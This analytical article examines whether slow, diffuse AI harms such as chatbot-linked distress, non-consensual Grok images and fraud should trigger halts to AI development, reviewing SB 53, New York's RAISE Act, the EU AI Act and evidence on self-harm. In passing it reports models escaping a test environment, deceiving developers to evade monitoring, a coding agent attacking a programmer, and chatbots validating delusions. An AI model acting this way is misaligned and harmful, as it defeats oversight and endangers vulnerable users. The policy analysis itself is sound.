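# Diffuse and cumulative AI harms versus discrete catastrophes as triggers for halting AI development

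## What is a diffuse harm, and what would a halt be?

Proposals to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) once it has done harm usually concern one large event, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or the collapse of a power grid. Much of the harm that people attribute to AI today consists of many separate cases, such as someone in distress who gets worse over months of talking to a chatbot, a retired couple who lose their savings to a caller with a cloned voice, or a small firm that pays off an intruder. No single case like these would lead anyone to call a halt. Added up over a year and a large population, they might do more damage than the disaster in the proposals. It is an open question whether a rule for halting AI development should count this combined harm.

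### Frontier models, halts and triggers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the British government's definition and notes that an early version referred to "today's most advanced models" and the later one to "the most advanced models", so the frontier moves as models improve. The paper's examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which is near the frontier in late 2026. When a harm is slow, the model that a victim used may have stopped being a frontier model long before anyone counts the case.

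A halt is a stop to training or releasing frontier models, by one developer or by all of them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give its main goal as stopping the advance of AI capabilities worldwide. They distinguish three activities that an authority might restrict: training, the long computation that produces a model; post-training, further tuning that changes what a finished model does; and inference, running the model to answer users. Once a dangerous model exists, it is too late to prevent it by limiting training, so the authority has to restrict inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a narrower regime. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, monitor chips to check compliance, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems, which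 the plan treats as not catastrophically dangerous. A product withdrawal, by contrast, takes one product or feature out of use but does not restrict training.

A halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a halt when it is met. Safety regulators in other industries have long used similar limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Fixing the number beforehand makes it harder to rationalize a convenient answer later. But these limits apply to estimates of future risk, and Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable for AI to be the sole basis for a decision. A trigger based on harm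 already done doesn't require a forecast, but it can't start a halt until that harm has occurred.

When people imagine waiting for harm before halting AI development, they usually have in mind a discrete catastrophe, a single event with a beginning and an end whose damage is severe enough on its own to count. "Last-minute Wake-up", one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues describe, assumes that world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. The leaders then deal with an acute emergency and afterwards set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. The plan does not strictly require a single event, but it is hard to picture an acute emergency without one.

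### Diffuse harm and cumulative harm

A harm is diffuse if it falls on many victims and each case is too small or too ordinary to count on its own. A harm is cumulative if it matters because of its total over time. Either can occur without the other, though people often conflate them because the familiar examples have both properties.

A harm can be diffuse without being cumulative. If a faulty update led an AI assistant to give a million people the wrong deadline for a tax form, and each paid a ten-dollar fine, the total loss would be ten million dollars. But if the developer corrected the error that evening, the harm would not build up after the first day. A harm can also be cumulative while affecting only one person. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other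 people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the user's view until the user finds it hard to consider any other. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens.

Their example also brings out an ambiguity in the word "cumulative". Sometimes harm accumulates by plain addition, as fraud losses do. In other cases the early steps change the effect of the later ones: an answer gains credibility through repetition, or details that a user shared for separate tasks become revealing in combination. Li and colleagues accordingly call accumulation "more than a count of small failures". A trigger based on totals suits the additive kind. It would register the other kind only when the process ends in something that an outsider can count, such as a hospital admission. (Both are more modest than the accumulation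 in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), where many adverse events together bring about an existential catastrophe.)

Many unconnected users used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The harm was both diffuse and cumulative. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite a peak of about 6,700 such images an hour. On their five-level severity scale, a single image might rate 2 or 3, and they rated the episode as a whole at 4 or 5. Yet when they scored it one category of harm at a time, no category rose above 3. The scale had descriptors for deaths and money but none that fitted loss of dignity, so part of the difficulty with diffuse harm comes from the scale used to measure it.

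Disaster researchers make a similar distinction for floods and earthquakes. *Intensive disaster risk* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers severe disasters of medium to low frequency. UNDRR's *Extensive disaster risk* (2017) covers low-severity events that recur often, such as local floods. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, extensive risk has its own causes and its own pattern of losses, so it is not just a minor version of intensive risk. If the same holds for AI, lowering the threshold in a rule designed for catastrophes is unlikely to make it work for diffuse harm.

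Unlike a local flood, some of the harm that people attribute to AI has no date. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning ongoing harm in a large population with no clear start or end and no single incident to pick out. Their main example is an October 2025 disclosure by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed signs of serious mental distress. Gomez and colleagues put that at around 500,000 people. To estimate how many of them the chatbot made worse, one needs a baseline, which is the amount of distress the same population would show without it.

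It is hard to write a trigger for a standing condition. A trigger that requires only the presence of the harm is always on and so meaningless, while one that requires an event never goes off. Banks face the same problem with fraud, which never stops. They compare losses with a baseline and act when losses exceed a tolerance level they set in advance.

### Steps of response

Many measures fall between doing nothing and halting an industry. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, lists many for models already in use: bans on individual users, caps on the number of prompts, filters on outputs, limits on high-stakes uses, and finally removal from the market until an independent review approves the model's return. With pauses in training and national measures added, the options can be grouped into six steps, ordered roughly by breadth.

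| Step | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a safeguard | One behaviour or feature | The rest of the product |
| Excluding a group of users | Use by that group | Use by everyone else |
| Withdrawing a model | All use of that model | Other models, and training |
| Blocking a service in a country | Use inside that country | Use elsewhere, and training |
| Pausing training at one developer | That developer's work on new models | Its existing models, and its rivals' work |
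| Halting the whole sector | New frontier models from anyone | Existing models, unless the halt also restricts inference |

Only the last two rows are halts. The others act on products that people already use.

The images from Grok led to two of these steps within days of each other in January 2026. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Musk's Grok as backlash grows over AI images* (Abraham) reported that xAI changed a safeguard by limiting its image tools to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the change "insulting" to victims. Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked the service, and the Malaysian regulator cited "repeated misuse" and said the block would stay until effective safeguards were in place. A Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 had a wider reach, and *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it forced ByteDance,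 Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps. These product withdrawals were not a halt, because the rule concerned a type of app and not the training of models.

An order to restrict access to a model can lead to its full withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, the United States government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic then trained a filter against a known method of bypassing the safeguards, which allowed access to return in stages up to July 1. Accumulated harm played no part in the episode. The government cited the bypass method, and Anthropic answered that nobody had shown any harm.

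Even the lower steps are uncommon. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. He found no stop of any kind in 972 of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm. He counted only interruptions of the system while the harm was under way, not lawsuits or later patches. The database will tend to leave out cases in which someone quietly stopped a system in time, so the share can't be generalized to all AI use. It still suggests that a halt would be far from ordinary practice.

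So far, a halt of the whole sector has only been proposed. Perez describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement appeared days after a discrete incident, OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment. Barnett and colleagues judge that most plans for a halt depend on at least some technology that does not yet have a working prototype.

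### Sixty deaths and six hundred

A rule might halt AI development when a single event causes more than 50 deaths. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has a similar threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, though it requires a report, not a halt. If an AI system caused an accident that killed 60 people, the rule would trigger a halt at once. It would not trigger one if an AI system caused 600 deaths over a year, one at a time and in different places. No number of such deaths would be enough, because the rule depends only on the size of the largest event, and each of these events is a single death.

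A cumulative trigger depends on a total, a rate or a trend. Here it would add up the deaths over some period and compare the sum with a limit. With a limit of 50, both years would set it off, and the scattered deaths, at 1.6 a day, would do so after about a month. With a limit of 100, only the scattered deaths would set it off. A cumulative trigger can therefore miss an accident that a single-event rule would catch, so anyone worried about both kinds of harm would need both rules. The period matters as much as the limit. If deaths were added up indefinitely, one a month would pass 50 in a little over four years.

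Much also depends on what counts as one event. An aggregation rule specifies when to assess several incidents as one. If all 600 deaths result from the same defect, such a rule could treat them as a single event, which would trigger the original rule without changing its threshold. The example also assumes that the AI system caused every death, which is the hardest thing to establish when real deaths occur one at a time.

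Many people will say that a rule for halting AI development should not ignore the 600 deaths, because the total is what matters. A death is no worse for the person who dies when others die in the same event, and a rule that requires a halt after 60 deaths together but not after 600 separate ones seems to put the smaller harm first.

Others will answer that we can learn something from a single event that we can't learn from a total. Some official practice gives large accidents extra weight. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major hazards, quotes the principle that judgments about safety spending should reflect the risk of large numbers of people "being killed in one go". One way to express this is to give an accident with N deaths a weight of N^α, with α greater than 1. A lone death counts as 1 whatever the exponent, so 600 scattered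 deaths count as 600. A single accident that kills 60 people outweighs them only if α is above roughly 1.56. If α is 1.2, the accident counts as much as 136 separate deaths.

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, an article from 1984, argues that no function of the number of deaths can capture what an accident means to a society, in part because accidents are signals of future trouble. If 60 people died because a model had an ability that nobody knew about, experts would change their expectations of the next model much more than if the deaths had a cause that engineers already understood.

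This is the better defence of the single-event rule, but it also supports a rule based on changes in the rate of harm. By the third year of a steady 600 deaths a year, we learn little from the figure. We would learn a good deal from a jump to 1,200 after the release of a new model, and nobody would find that jump by looking at the largest event. For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues similarly want the alarm to depend on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm.

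The disagreement stems from another one about what a halt is for. If a halt is meant to stop deaths that are happening now, the total number of deaths is the natural measure, but then one has to explain why anyone should stop work on new models when an existing model is doing the harm and its developer could fix or withdraw it. If a halt is a precaution against harm from future models, the total matters only as evidence about those models. It could be such evidence if, for instance, deaths kept rising while developers kept adding safeguards.

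## Do present rules count harm that builds up?

Any law on frontier models must define which harms count, so legislators have already had to choose whether to measure harm by the largest single event or by the total. California, New York and Illinois chose the single event, so 600 deaths spread across separate incidents would not count under any of the three laws. The European Union (EU) also assesses cases one by one, but a single death is enough to count, and the European Commission can take a model off the market. None of these laws contains a trigger for halting development, and most of them instead require a report.

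### California's "single incident"

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and requires the largest of them to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the enacted text).

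The definition also applies only when the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

Suppose that over a year unconnected gangs use a frontier model to break into 25,000 small firms, and each firm loses $50,000. The total loss of $1.25 billion is over the limit, but the break-ins are not a single incident on any ordinary reading. Even if they were, they would not count, because the gangs direct the attacks, so there is human oversight. A scam run by a person is excluded for the same reason. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot are also excluded, because encouraging self-harm is not on the list of conduct. Deleting the word "single" would therefore add little beyond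 crimes that models commit many times without supervision.

SB 53 does not define "incident". If one faulty update led to 600 deaths over the following months, a lawyer could argue that the update was the incident. The bill's history makes that argument harder. In July 2025 the wording was "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That draft set the limit at 100 people and included models that merely assist in a cyberattack, so it would have covered the gangs. The version the committee analysed in September omitted "scheme" and "course of conduct". The committee attributed the bill's narrower definitions to "opposition concerns" and did not discuss these words in particular, but a court might well read the deletion as deliberate.

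California requires developers to report some incidents with far fewer than 50 victims. They must report a loss of control over a model, or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. California therefore counts small harms when they are signs of a dangerous model, but it doesn't treat a long series of ordinary deaths as such a sign.

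Developers must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't let officials stop a model. From 2027 the office will publish "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents every year, but the totals will include only incidents that qualified individually.

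An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. According to the committee's July analysis, it would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Its definition of critical harm also covered cumulative damage in one area, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where either a single attack or a series could meet the $500 million threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

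### New York's first version

For about three months, New York had a rule that came closer to counting cumulative harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition did not limit that harm to a single incident or a set period. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

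The range of conduct was also wider than in California. Besides weapons, it included anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Intentionally aiding a suicide is manslaughter in New York, so an attorney general might have argued that chatbot-linked deaths counted toward the total. That argument would have been difficult to make, because it is unclear how a court would apply intent to a chatbot, or whether a conversation with a user lacks human intervention. Still, a hundred such deaths over any number of years could have served as evidence for an order against deploying the model, which no other American text discussed here would have allowed.

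Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on December 19, 2025, and an amendment aligning it with California on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has the "single incident" wording, the threshold of more than 50 people, and the same three kinds of conduct. Developers must report within 72 hours. The text no longer includes the ban on risky deployment or the injunction, and the maximum penalty has fallen from $30 million to $3 million.

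One clause still prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state office that administers the Act may add reporting requirements by regulation. It could perhaps use that power to ask developers for totals, but it could not order a halt because of them.

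Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which again requires a "single incident" (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. According to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the governor signed the bill on July 6, and the penalties are the same as in New York. Large developers must also undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The auditors will check compliance with the law, which does not require a count of small harms, so they have no reason to look for one. Both the Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act take effect on January 1, 2027.

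### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for each case. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so each of the 600 deaths could qualify if the provider connected it with the system.

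European authorities could in principle build a total from individual reports, but no rule requires anyone to combine the reports or publish the result. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that reports about high-risk systems under Article 73 go to national authorities, while those about the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. The Act also requires companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyse the data.

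Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering diffuse harm. It defines systemic risk partly by actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety or society as a whole, which can spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition doesn't require a single event. Article 93 allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A steady rise in harm could be the Commission's reason for doing so, but the Act sets no level of harm at which it must act. The power also covers only the model on the market, so the developer could continue training the next one.

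The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, also covers training. Signatories promise to stop developing or releasing a model if they do not judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company makes that judgement using criteria it sets itself, and those criteria need not include a running total of harm.

| Rule | Could a total count? | Strongest consequence |
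|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Ban on releasing the model |
| California SB 53 | No, "single incident" | Report; penalty up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Yes, for weapons and unsupervised crimes | Ban on deploying the model; injunction |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No, "single incident" | Report; penalty up to $3 million |
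| Illinois SB 315 | No, "single incident" | Report and audit; penalty up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, as systemic risk, with no set amount | Withdrawal or recall of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | If the developer chooses | Developer's own decision to stop |

### The developers' own frameworks

Large developers also publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition did not require a single event, so a harm that killed 600 people a year could meet it in a little over three years, when the total reached 2,000. But OpenAI also tracked a type of risk only if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and most harm that accumulates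 slowly is neither.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures and added that the model must have caused the damage directly and that the damage would not have happened without it. This is very hard to show for any one death after months of conversation. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions. That process is cumulative, but the threshold concerns what a model can do. All three documents rest on capability tests, so a company could comply fully with them without counting the harm its products had already done.

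A cumulative trigger could still be useful in a framework, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promised to stop training once cumulative harm reached a certain total, and then carried on, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company could easily drop the promise, since it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its lawyers might also object that the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, which would limit it to single incidents.

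### A test with ten incidents

An obvious remedy is an aggregation rule, and Gomez and colleagues tested one. They wrote criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents, asking at each step what the evidence available at the time would have led an official to do. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. An incident could end in escalation, an alert to other countries, or no action ("discard").

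The official goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, as many do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, assess them as one.
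5. What category of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it take more than one country?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure other systems may share?

The fourth is the aggregation rule. Apart from the immediate cases under the third, the paper's basic route to escalation requires a severity of at least 4 and spread across borders.

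| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious psychological harm | Escalate |
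| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used generated articles | Escalate |
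| A pro-Russian network of over 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Five of the ten incidents escalated. Gomez and colleagues picked the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so that proportion doesn't show how often such a rule would be triggered in practice, or how often it would be triggered needlessly. The two diffuse cases, the images and the psychological harm, are more informative. An assessor could not say of any one image or conversation that the harm would not have occurred without the AI. Each case was below the threshold until the fourth criterion grouped it with others. The paper reports that both then escalated on severity.

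That last step seems inconsistent with the scores. The psychological-harm case and the Grok images each got a 3 in several categories of harm and a 4 in none, and the criteria include no way to combine 3s from different categories. Under a literal reading of the fifth criterion, neither case should have escalated on severity. Perhaps the assessors considered each episode as a whole, including how regulators had reacted, and judged it severe despite its scores.

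That may have been a sensible judgement, but it is a poor basis for a halt, because the developer would point to the written scale and have a good case. Adding harms across categories might solve the problem, but it is controversial because someone has to decide how much distress equals how much lost money. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors might decide such cases differently.

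### Why the rules miss these cases

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to four patterns in how legislators design these rules. The first is requiring confirmed harm when waiting for it is dangerous. If a model helps someone with a biological weapon, the developer may see the conversation but never learn what happened next. By contrast, World Health Organization rules oblige countries to report a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no one organisation can see both the cause and the result. They quote SB 53's rule on stolen weights from the chapter on whistleblowers, where it requires death, injury or property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports is even narrower, because it leaves out property damage. A cumulative trigger is also designed to wait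 for harm, so it cannot replace a rule for weapons or loss of control.

The second pattern is that rules assess each incident alone, as all three American laws do with the phrase "single incident." Legislators can write rules that combine incidents, as European rules do by requiring banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

The third is a threshold that nobody can test in practice. To apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are clearer, but they leave out a great deal of harm. Gomez and colleagues imagine a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below those thresholds because it seriously injures fewer than 50 people and costs less than $1 billion.

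The last pattern is applying rules written for events to standing conditions. Gomez and Machado's shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (2026), lists only the first three patterns. It discusses standing harms under next steps, where it calls for agreed baselines.

Changing the wording of a trigger would not be enough. Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger depends on definitions of harm, and definitions are useful only if someone has the data to apply them. For most types of incident, the developers have nearly all of the early evidence and the least incentive to report it. Some of what they publish is hard to compare. OpenAI's figure for users in distress covers signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for what it calls "disempowerment potential", found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000,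 and saw the share grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The two categories overlap but do not match, so an official could not simply add the figures to get a total for both companies.

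## How much self-harm can be attributed to chatbots?

Nobody knows how many people have harmed themselves because of a chatbot. Most published figures cover how many people in distress talk to chatbots, not how many get worse as a result. Some people may also feel better, or stay alive, because a chatbot answered when nobody else was there. A trigger based on deaths requires an estimate of how many people chatbots make worse, and a trigger based on the overall effect also requires an estimate of how many they help. Developers have fairly good data on how many users are in distress, but there is little evidence on how many get worse or better because of a chatbot.

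### Users in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives the share of users who show signs of each of three problems in a given week. The last column below converts those shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026).

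| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania. OpenAI estimated suicidal planning separately, at about twice that share. The rows can't simply be added, because one person may show several signs.

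OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, small differences in method can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that 0.10% of users express suicidal planning in a given week. A classifier that catches nine in ten of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users would put the share at 0.14%, and more than a third of the users it flagged would be false alarms. The company also expects to keep revising its definitions, so later measurements may not be comparable with these. This is a problem for a cumulative trigger, because a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% could come from a new definition rather than a change in users.

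The shares also don't show that chatbots attract or create unusual distress, because any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, regardless of how it affects them. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20.4% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the survey asked every participant, whereas OpenAI could count only people who revealed such thoughts to the chatbot within a single week.

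Sharma and colleagues came a little closer to measuring harm in Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, because they looked at what the chatbot wrote as well as at the user's state. They used Anthropic's models to classify conversations from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076% there was a severe potential for what they call reality distortion, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief. In 0.048% they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They regard this as a lower bound, since someone who acts on a delusion may never come back to mention it. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, which they use for illustration, 0.076% would be 76,000.

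These are shares of conversations, not of users, and like OpenAI's figures they don't measure self-harm. The rise that Sharma and colleagues found over the preceding year is uncertain, because they could check it only in conversations that users chose to rate, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Those users gave problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to harm.

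### Users made worse

Attempts to count cases have produced numbers that differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations a year in the United States encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database, which gave a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that total came from three composite entries, one of which was an OpenAI statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts. Without those entries and the duplicates, three cases remained, with four people harmed. The large total consisted mostly of people in distress, while the small one included only people whose cases had become public.

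News coverage gives a somewhat larger number. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles about psychiatric crises that followed chatbot use, but they described only 36 different cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from a survey of people who believed that a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the belief. Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Respondents chose to take part and nobody verified their accounts, so the paper treats the reports as an early signal, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

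Medical records avoid some of this self-selection. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search found 126 patients, and two assessors judged the notes of 38 compatible with a harmful effect, most often on delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6). Another 32 seemed to have used a chatbot constructively, such as for company or to understand a diagnosis. Clinicians hadn't systematically asked about chatbots, so these counts can't be used to calculate rates, and the notes don't show how a patient would have fared without the chatbot. Østergaard still thinks the evidence is good enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, according to Aarhus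 University's *New research*. This seems a reasonable basis for a doctor's advice, but the study can't be used to estimate how many people chatbots have harmed.

Surveys of young users give by far the largest figures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. If these rates held nationally, millions of teenagers would report the same. It is unclear what respondents counted as encouragement, and the survey did not measure whether they then came to harm. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that the incident database, with its handful of cases, is anywhere near complete.

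Much of the research tests chatbots' replies without measuring their effect on users. OpenAI rated its October 2025 model as compliant with its own standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed independent tests and found that nearly all of them used a single message written by a researcher. Chatbots did much worse when the risk was indirect or emerged gradually, as it often does with teenagers. The review concludes that the effect of chatbots on young people's actual suicide risk is unknown. No published study appears to have examined yet whether chatbot use has changed suicide rates or emergency visits for self-harm.

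### Users helped

The evidence on benefits is better because researchers can randomly assign people to a treatment they expect to help. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots designed to deliver a standard form of psychotherapy. Across ten trials with 1,301 participants, depression scores fell by 0.40 standard deviations relative to the control groups, a modest but useful effect. Across eight trials, the difference for anxiety was 0.03 and could easily have been due to chance. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a trial of a generative therapy chatbot with larger effects, between 0.63 and 0.90, on depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

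Most people in distress, however, use general-purpose chatbots or companion apps instead of these tools, and the effects of those are closer to zero. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and the word games were more habit-forming. In a larger trial cited in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a single 20-minute session, sometimes on decisions that were hard to reverse, but they were no better off two to three weeks later.

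If a chatbot slightly cheers up 99 people and seriously harms the hundredth, its average effect may still be zero or even positive. The trials are also far too small to detect an effect on suicides. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. Comparing ChatGPT with no chatbot is the right way to judge a general-purpose product, but at the world's average suicide rate, a group of 185 people would have about one suicide every 60 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate within a year, at the conventional 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 270,000 people in each group.

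Trials can show whether chatbots make the typical user a little happier or sadder, and so far they have found little effect either way from general-purpose chatbots. To study the rare, severe outcomes that a halt trigger would count, we need data from whole populations.

### A billion users and a 1% effect

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot every week, half as many again as the 800 million for ChatGPT alone in 2025. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, which is about 9 per 100,000. If users die at that rate and chatbots have no effect whatsoever, the number of deaths among users in a year will be

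1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000.

That is about 2,100 a week. Nearly all of these people will have used a chatbot shortly before they died, because they used one every week, so recent use is almost no evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death. A transcript is better evidence because it contains what the chatbot wrote, but it still doesn't settle whether the chatbot contributed. In one lawsuit, parents allege that ChatGPT validated their 16-year-old son's self-destructive thoughts. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the cause of death, citing the son's existing problems and more than 100 occasions when the chatbot directed him to seek help.

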